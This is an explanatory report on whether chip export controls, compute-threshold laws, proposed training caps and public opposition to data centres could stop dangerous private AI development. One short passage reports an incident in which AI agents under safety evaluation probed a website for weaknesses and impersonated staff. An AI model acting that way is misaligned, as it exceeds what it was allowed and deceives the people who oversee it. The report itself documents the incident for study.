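# Can hardware limits and public pressure prevent dangerous private AI development?

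## Why would anyone try to control AI by controlling hardware?

Private companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, using specialised chips that work together by the tens or hundreds of thousands. A government that tracks or restricts these chips gains some influence over who builds AI and on what scale, without having to police software, which anyone can copy. This approach is called compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power that trains or runs an AI system.

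Some hardware controls are already law. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments impose legal obligations on developers whose models use more than a set amount of training compute. Other controls, such as legal caps on compute or chips with built-in limits on their use, are still proposals. Residents of many places have also begun to oppose the data centres that house the chips, and some campaigners want to halt the most powerful AI altogether.

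Could chip controls, public opposition or both prevent a private developer from building dangerous AI? A private developer here means any company, group or individual that builds AI outside a state programme. These developers differ widely, so a measure that stops one may not affect another.

### Four private developers

The frontier companies, whose models are the most capable at any given time, use very large numbers of chips. These are usually counted in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (an AI chip released in 2022) that would provide the same processing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These estimates are uncertain, and the range for Google DeepMind is 1 million to 2.5 million.

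Smaller firms own no hardware and rent chips from a cloud provider. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their chips, but on a larger scale. Start-ups rarely have another option. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) observed that almost all developers of advanced AI, including France's Mistral, which had presented itself as a European champion, had struck deals for compute with large American technology companies.

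A small group with a few servers of its own is a different case. It might be a university laboratory, a modest business, or a few people with money and a dangerous plan. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which makes the fullest case for governing AI through hardware, cites a power draw of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the eight chips cost about $272,000. That is a lot for a household but very little for a company, and the server fits in an ordinary room.

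Finally, there are people with gaming computers. Nobody trains a frontier model on one graphics card, but the owner of one can run, and to some extent modify, an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters the developer has published. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) lists a later post on his weblog, from November 2026, about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on his laptop.

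### What "dangerous" means

People who want limits on AI worry about several dangers. One is misuse, in which a person uses a capable system to do harm, such as breaking into computers or making a weapon. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. These scores measure what a model can do in a test, not how much damage criminals will do with it.

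Loss of control is the danger that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. In one small precursor in October 2026, AI agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff during safety evaluations involving the firm Trajectory Labs, according to an incident report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The agents reached no private data.

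The third worry is that AI could automate its own development and advance too fast for anyone outside the company, and perhaps inside it, to follow. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists an October 2026 estimate that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month. But in November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the top two on its capabilities index, on a set of real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

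Experts disagree widely about how likely all this is, and most of all about loss of control. Some think a catastrophe is a serious possibility in the near term, while others doubt that present methods lead anywhere near one. The case for hardware control can be made without settling this dispute, but it requires that the dangerous systems, whichever they turn out to be, take a great deal of compute to build or run.

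### Counting computation

During training, the developer's chips process huge quantities of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Post-training is further training of an existing model, and includes reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful attempts at a task. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question. One running copy of a frontier model needed perhaps a few dozen chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote, but a company with many millions of customers runs many copies. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for inference and half for research and training, according to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures.

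A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. People often confuse the two measures, which are related in the same way as distance and speed.

A developer training a model on 30,000 H100s for 45 days could use at most about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and by the roughly 3.9 million seconds in 45 days. Real runs never reach this maximum because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the total is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

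The largest training run in Epoch AI's list of key findings used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. On the same assumptions, that run would take nearly five months on 100,000 H100s and about 5,000 years on one eight-chip server.

Some 2026 runs are probably larger, though firm numbers are scarce. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, informally guesses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for what is "probably Mythos 5". Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's more careful estimates, says that a "confident" figure may be off by a factor of three in either direction and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. A regulator who relied on outsiders' estimates could easily misjudge whether a model crosses a legal threshold.

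Compute for training frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025. If trends hold, there will be around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

A bigger training run does not always produce a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* reported that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. The compute total for a training run also leaves out the experiments that precede it. OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* says GPT-5 probably took more when experiments are included.

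The H100-equivalent is a unit for measuring stocks of chips, as FLOP is for training runs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### Why compute and not something else

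AI development needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government might in principle try to control any of them. Sastry and colleagues compared these inputs and the resulting trained model on four properties that make something governable. They rated only compute high on all four.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
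| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply chain | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they use. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the size Amazon's cloud division had announced when Sastry and colleagues published their paper, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking. Epoch AI estimates that today's largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A site that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. Its owner needs permits and a power supply, and satellites can photograph the construction. Sastry and colleagues concede that someone might hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that a photograph of a building does not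 show what computations run inside.

A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect an unwanted user, and computing time used by one customer is unavailable to others. Once an algorithm is published, nobody can cut off its users, and any number of people can use it at once. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Controls on physical goods are imperfect too, so "high" in the table does not mean total. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

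Hardware is easier to quantify than talent. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Citation counts are a weak guide to which scientists are productive, and they vary by field and favour older researchers. A free society also has good reasons not to license researchers in the way it might license machines.

These ratings are judgments, not measurements. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, calls suspicion on that account "healthy". It also acknowledges limits to the argument. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins with superhuman accuracy, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than one five-thousandth of the figure for Grok 4. A dangerous model trained with that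 little compute would fall below any limit high enough to leave ordinary research alone. Better methods also keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires. And the fact that governments can control compute doesn't mean they should, since the same powers could be used to invade privacy or to entrench whoever holds them.

### From the lithography machine to the cloud

The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, starting with the machines used to make chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without them, but much less efficiently.

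The customer that matters most for controlling AI is TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan. Its share of all contract chipmaking, including phone chips and much else, reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) puts Samsung at 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC at 5.4. Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the new 2-nanometre generation to market before TSMC, as TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted, though these were processors for personal computers and phones, not AI accelerators.

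TSMC joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component of an AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory. Its supply was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip output in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

AI chip companies mostly design their chips and leave the manufacturing to TSMC. By late 2025, Nvidia's designs supplied over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use. Google came second and is growing fast. Epoch AI lists an estimate that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. Huawei accounted for roughly 6 per cent of chips in 2025. It relies on a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls cut its access to TSMC. Its large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has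 about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

The chain ends with the companies that own the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* ranks Google first among them. All but Meta rent chips out on a large scale, so ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world total, so an authority that watched only those developers would probably miss most of the compute.

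Where a government intervenes in the chip supply chain determines who is affected and how soon. Restricting ASML's chipmaking machines affects everyone downstream, including harmless users, but only after years, as new factories fail to open. Requiring cloud providers to identify their customers could take effect within months, but would not affect anyone who already owns a server.

### How pressure could become a limit

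Voters and campaigners who think some AI development is too dangerous to allow might persuade legislators to limit it. Opponents might also fight permits and power connections for data centres until a developer has nowhere to install its chips. A press report quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* described protests in many American communities over electricity prices, water and the environment, and predicted that data centres would be a major issue in the November 2026 elections. Those complaints don't include dangerous AI, but blocking a data centre for any reason still prevents chips from being installed there.

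Governments can regulate chips with or without a public movement behind them. They can refuse export licences, require owners to register their hardware, make cloud providers report large customers, or forbid training runs above a certain size.

The remaining option is for the hardware itself to enforce the rule. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that can form fast connections with only a limited number of others, which would make it hard to build a large cluster from them, and chips that an authority could restrict remotely. They also consider cryptographic locks that would let a large training run start only with the consent of several parties, much as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to unlock them. Chip designers would have little commercial reason to add such features voluntarily, so this route probably depends on a law, which politicians would need some reason to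 pass. Only the obstruction of building sites can begin without national legislation.

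## What limits do governments place on chips and AI developers today?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to prohibit private companies on its territory from training AI models above a certain size. The laws in force are of two other kinds. Export controls restrict who may obtain advanced chips, based on where the buyer is located or where its parent company has its headquarters. Newer laws in the European Union and some American states impose duties on developers that use a great deal of compute, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents, but allow them to train models of any size.

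### Who may buy the chips

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues these licences for chips. Its first controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised them. The controls cover advanced chips and the servers that contain them. Sellers need a licence to ship these to China or Macau, or to a company elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in either place, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

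BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,832.

How strict a licence requirement is depends on how officials decide applications. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau and began to judge them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen out unauthorised remote users.

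By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the H200, the main chip involved. An H200 has the same total processing performance as an H100. If most of the approved chips were H200s, the approvals covered about half as much computing power as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

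### Renting instead of buying

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy these chips could rent them in another country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes largely to data centres built to serve Chinese customers.

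In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close the gap. The rule includes the restrictions on Southeast Asia, though press accounts sometimes describe them as a separate step and give different dates. BIS's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is dated 15 November. BIS filed the rule for public inspection on the 16th, and it took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Reuters article in The Standard dates the Southeast Asian restrictions to the 17th.

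The main provision applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from a listed country. The list consists of Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is "from" a country if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. Data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between linked buildings.

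The threshold is low. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would exceed it, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The 758 H100s would cost about $26 million at their release price, and their servers would draw about one megawatt. In earlier guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts.

BIS relies on suppliers to find out who the final users are. A chip seller must be able to show how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The obligation continues after delivery. An operator that later starts providing that much compute to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. An operator that was already doing so has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to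 obtain one. The sole exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, and suppliers that rely on it must report the arrangement to BIS.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports include the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the ultimate destination. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their own processors made abroad.

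BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. It had urged Congress to pass a separate bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, but according to WilmerHale, Congress has not passed it. BIS also maintains that rentals in which a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's compute have been illegal since 2023, which will surprise operators who relied on the earlier advice.

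The November rule also has a large geographical gap. It does not cover anyone who rents chips in an American data centre, including a Chinese company, because those chips have not left the country.

### Bills before Congress

Three more measures were close to passing at the start of December. Leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill, and the last lawmaker whose consent they needed gave it on 3 December, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet published the final text or voted on it. The measures have a good chance of passing because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but the White House often lobbies for last-minute changes.

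The AI Overwatch Act has changed a good deal since it was introduced. The original bill would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain sales to China, so that Congress could block them, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Lau and colleagues describe a later draft that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Eastland, writing later still, says the ban would last at least 18 months and cover chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200. The bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centres.

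The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track or inventory advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would have to alert the government if they suspected chips had reached a prohibited user. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the chipmaking machines that ASML and its Japanese counterparts sell to China. It would also direct the US administration to impose its own controls on those foreign sales after a period of negotiation.

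Two other bills, which Eastland does not name, have each passed only one chamber of Congress. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would put the November rule on firmer legal ground. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

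Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, has proposed going further than the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he was preparing a bill to make the Commerce Department write rules requiring that chips be trackable and that they not start up without the proper export licence. But a company that bought and ran its chips in the United States would not need an export licence.

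### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Nvidia has acted on chip tracking before Congress. On 30 November, the day before a House committee questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI chips, unlike general cloud providers such as Amazon. The software lets an operator prove which chips it has and where they are, and the records feed BIS audits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*). Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

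This requirement is a condition of sale, not a law, and Nvidia can change it. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible, so the requirement marks a change of position. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small fraction of what OpenAI alone uses. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the requirement applies to "some" overseas providers that specialise in AI. It does not cover American neoclouds or companies that buy chips for their own use.

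Huang conceded in his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together.

### What the law requires of developers

The second kind of law applies to developers regardless of where they got their chips. The European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act all use the total compute of a training run as a trigger for legal duties. The main duties in the two American laws apply only to companies that also have large revenues.

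| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trigger | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Revenue trigger | None | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission; test the model; assess and reduce serious risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours |
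| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A model above the European compute threshold is presumed to pose the "systemic" risks this part of the law addresses, but its developer may argue that it does not. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold that poses such risks. The American threshold is ten times as high, so it covers far fewer models.

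The revenue test spares start-ups the cost of compliance, but revenue reflects a company's ability to handle paperwork rather than the danger of its models. A company with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a very large model and escape most of the duties, though California would still require it to publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents.

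These thresholds are based on the total computation used to train a model, while BIS's threshold for data centres is based on the speed of the chips. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about a year to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach the American 10^26. The United States requires a licence before a foreign data centre gives Chinese companies the use of a cluster this size, but an American company could run the same cluster at home for a decade without reaching the threshold in either state law.

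None of the three laws caps training. The strongest power belongs to the European Commission, which can require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. The developer could lose a large market, but it could still train the model and use it internally. The RAISE Act came closer to a prohibition in the version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. That version would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The clause applied only to release, and the legislature removed it when it amended the law to resemble California's. China also controls release, by making providers of many public generative AI services undergo a security assessment before launch.

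In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act in November. It would set a federal minimum while allowing state measures that are at least as protective, such as those above and Illinois's SB 315. Lau and colleagues report that it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI systems to help build new ones with little human involvement. These requirements address the worry that AI research could speed up unnoticed, but they would not stop the developer from continuing.

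### How many chips get through

The chip controls have been in force for four years, but how well they work is still unclear. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. The range is wide because there are no public records of smuggling, so estimates rely on indirect evidence.

Prosecutions are one such trace, and they give a firm but very incomplete count. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At the H100's release price, eight $100 million deals would buy about 24,000 chips, or fewer at black-market prices. That is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's lowest figure. The deals may have been much larger, and other networks have presumably escaped notice, but the gap suggests how much any estimate of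 the total depends on assumptions about undetected smuggling.

Trade figures show where chips went first, but not whether they were later sent elsewhere. When a small economy suddenly imports far more AI chips than its own companies could use, some of the chips may be going on to China. But Chinese customers might equally be using them over the internet, which BIS appeared to allow at the time.

Investigators can also compare what a customer bought with what its data centres contain. Such a comparison raised questions about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips on a large scale. In June 2025, Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a list of customers the company would not sell to, according to testimony reported in Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Yet in November 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told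 Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He later said Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's installations and counted every chip. After questions about discrepancies in Megaspeed's data centres, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the products, according to Mint's *Nvidia share price slips 3%*.

Commerce Department agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then passed to the Justice Department, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Lau and colleagues. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The case became a political scandal in the autumn of 2026, when the Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed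 and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.

There is still no proof that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The company denies wrongdoing, and Huang says he did not believe it was diverting them. The administration justified the listing by the risk of diversion but presented no evidence that any had happened. The case is better evidence of how little Nvidia knew. The House Foreign Affairs Committee says that in closed-door questioning, Huang could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why sales had stopped.

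As late as October 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson said that governments and the press had identified only "insignificant diversion". That is at least arguable for the cases that have come to light, but hard to defend as a description of the whole trade. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents would be a substantial stock for a Chinese developer, whatever share of Nvidia's sales they represent. Huang has since given up the stronger claim that there was no diversion. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

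### Rules aimed at China and the private developer at home

The chip controls are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows the chair, Senator Tim Scott, opening the hearing by describing a race that America must not lose. Slowing American companies would not serve that purpose, and the rules mostly avoid it. OpenAI and Anthropic can rent as many chips in the United States as they can pay for. If either installs chips in Malaysia, its supplier must file reports but needs no licence under the new regional rule.

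Smuggling is also a bigger problem when the target is a private group rather than a rival state, because a private group needs far fewer chips. The controls could slow China's AI industry even if hundreds of thousands of chips leaked through, as long as its total supply stayed well below what it would otherwise be. By the lowest estimate, smugglers have moved enough chips for about 380 clusters at BIS's 758-chip threshold, or more than 36,000 servers with eight chips each. If a small cluster were enough to build something dangerous, a control that leaked at that rate would not stop a determined buyer.

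On the other hand, domestic enforcement would have advantages that BIS lacks abroad. American investigators can search a building in Ohio with a warrant, while in Malaysia they depend on local authorities and on what the chip's seller chooses to find out. The November rule also contains much of the administrative method needed: a performance threshold, a way of adding linked sites together, checks on the customer's customers and a duty to report a change of use. But the government has no legal basis for applying any of it to an American developer in an American data centre. Export law covers goods that leave the country or change hands abroad, so Congress would have to pass a domestic statute, and none of the five chip bills is one.

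## Whom would a cap on computing power stop?

No law in force forbids training runs above a fixed number of FLOP, but several groups want governments to adopt such a cap. Their proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that the hardware for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million, based on a rental price they admit is optimistic. At the same price per operation, the strictest cap would forbid runs costing more than about $700,000, which many start-ups could afford, and the loosest would forbid only those costing more than about $700 million.

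### Caps from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. MIRI argues that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require permission for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

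A separate limit would bar anyone from post-training existing models with more than 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not recall those copies, but it could forbid anyone to improve them much.

The loosest cap comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2025) proposes limiting the computing power used to train and run AI, so that it becomes neither too powerful nor too fast. The essay's chapter *How to not build AGI* sets the training limit at 10^27 FLOP and the operating limit at 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. Developers would have to report their compute once it reached 10^25 FLOP for training or 10^18 FLOP/s for operation. Aguirre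 also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a plan to put all frontier development under a single international body, though he thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

The figure of 10^24 FLOP is older than MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban at the same level, with regulation starting at 10^21 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a combination of laws, chip tracking and hardware controls that would halt training above a critical size. It mentions 10^25 FLOP as a threshold that proposals often use to trigger closer scrutiny rather than a ban.

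| Training compute (FLOP) | Proposed or existing rule above this level | Models of roughly this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti: regulation | |
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues: permission and monitoring | AlphaFold 2 (less than 10^23) |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues: ban on post-training of existing models | |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, Miotti: ban on training | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24), DeepSeek-R1 (4 × 10^24), gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) |
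| 10^25 | Aguirre: reporting. EU law: safety duties | GPT-4, the first model above 10^25 |
| 10^26 | California and New York law: duties for large companies | Grok 3, the first model above 10^26; Grok 4 (5 × 10^26) |
| 10^27 | Aguirre: ban on training | Mythos 5 (1.3 × 10^27, an informal guess) |

The numbers differ mainly because the authors want to stop different things. Aguirre intends his cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, probably would not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society, and he relies on liability law and licensing to do that instead. He chose 10^27 FLOP because it was more than any existing system had used.

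MIRI wants development to stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research, but nobody knows how large a training run would produce such a system. Scher and colleagues therefore set their limit slightly below the models near the frontier in August 2025, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. They wanted a margin because better methods will make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable by the time any treaty takes effect.

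If the guess for Mythos 5 is right, the starting cap Aguirre proposed a year and a half ago would now prohibit an existing model. He also wants to count more of the compute behind a model than industry guidelines do, which would bring other recent models closer to the cap.

All these authors expect their limits to change. Miotti's treaty provides for a review at least once a year. In an emergency, the head of the technical body in MIRI's treaty could immediately change a threshold for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute.

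### Companies that use large numbers of chips

MIRI's cap would stop OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals from training any new general-purpose model near the present frontier. They could keep running their existing models in inspected data centres. Aguirre's cap would let them keep training models with up to 10^27 FLOP, so it would stop only the next increase in scale. His speed limit applies to a single AI system, including any networks connected to it, and not to everything a company runs. A regulator would have to decide when thousands of cooperating copies of a model count as one system.

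MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep running old models on the assumption that those models are safe to run. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence themselves. They warn that if developers train a model that can cause a catastrophe merely by being run, a treaty would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. Models have improved a good deal since then, so a government adopting the draft today would have to reassess whether existing models are safe to run.

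The two proposals would treat a start-up that rents its chips very differently. Aguirre's would not restrict its training runs below 10^25 FLOP. MIRI's would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP and require a licence for smaller ones from 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Before starting a licensed run, the start-up would have to show officials its training code and data, and it could use only techniques on an official list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present at the data centre and approve the run in writing, even if an American company were spending only $10,000 on it.

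An earlier draft was easier on developers because it counted 30 days without a response from an international agency as approval, unless the agency asked for more time. That draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Both versions allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, which could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

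### What can someone do with 16 chips?

A group that owns its hardware has no cloud provider to report it, so MIRI would also bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The threshold in the November export rule on remote access is much higher, at 758.

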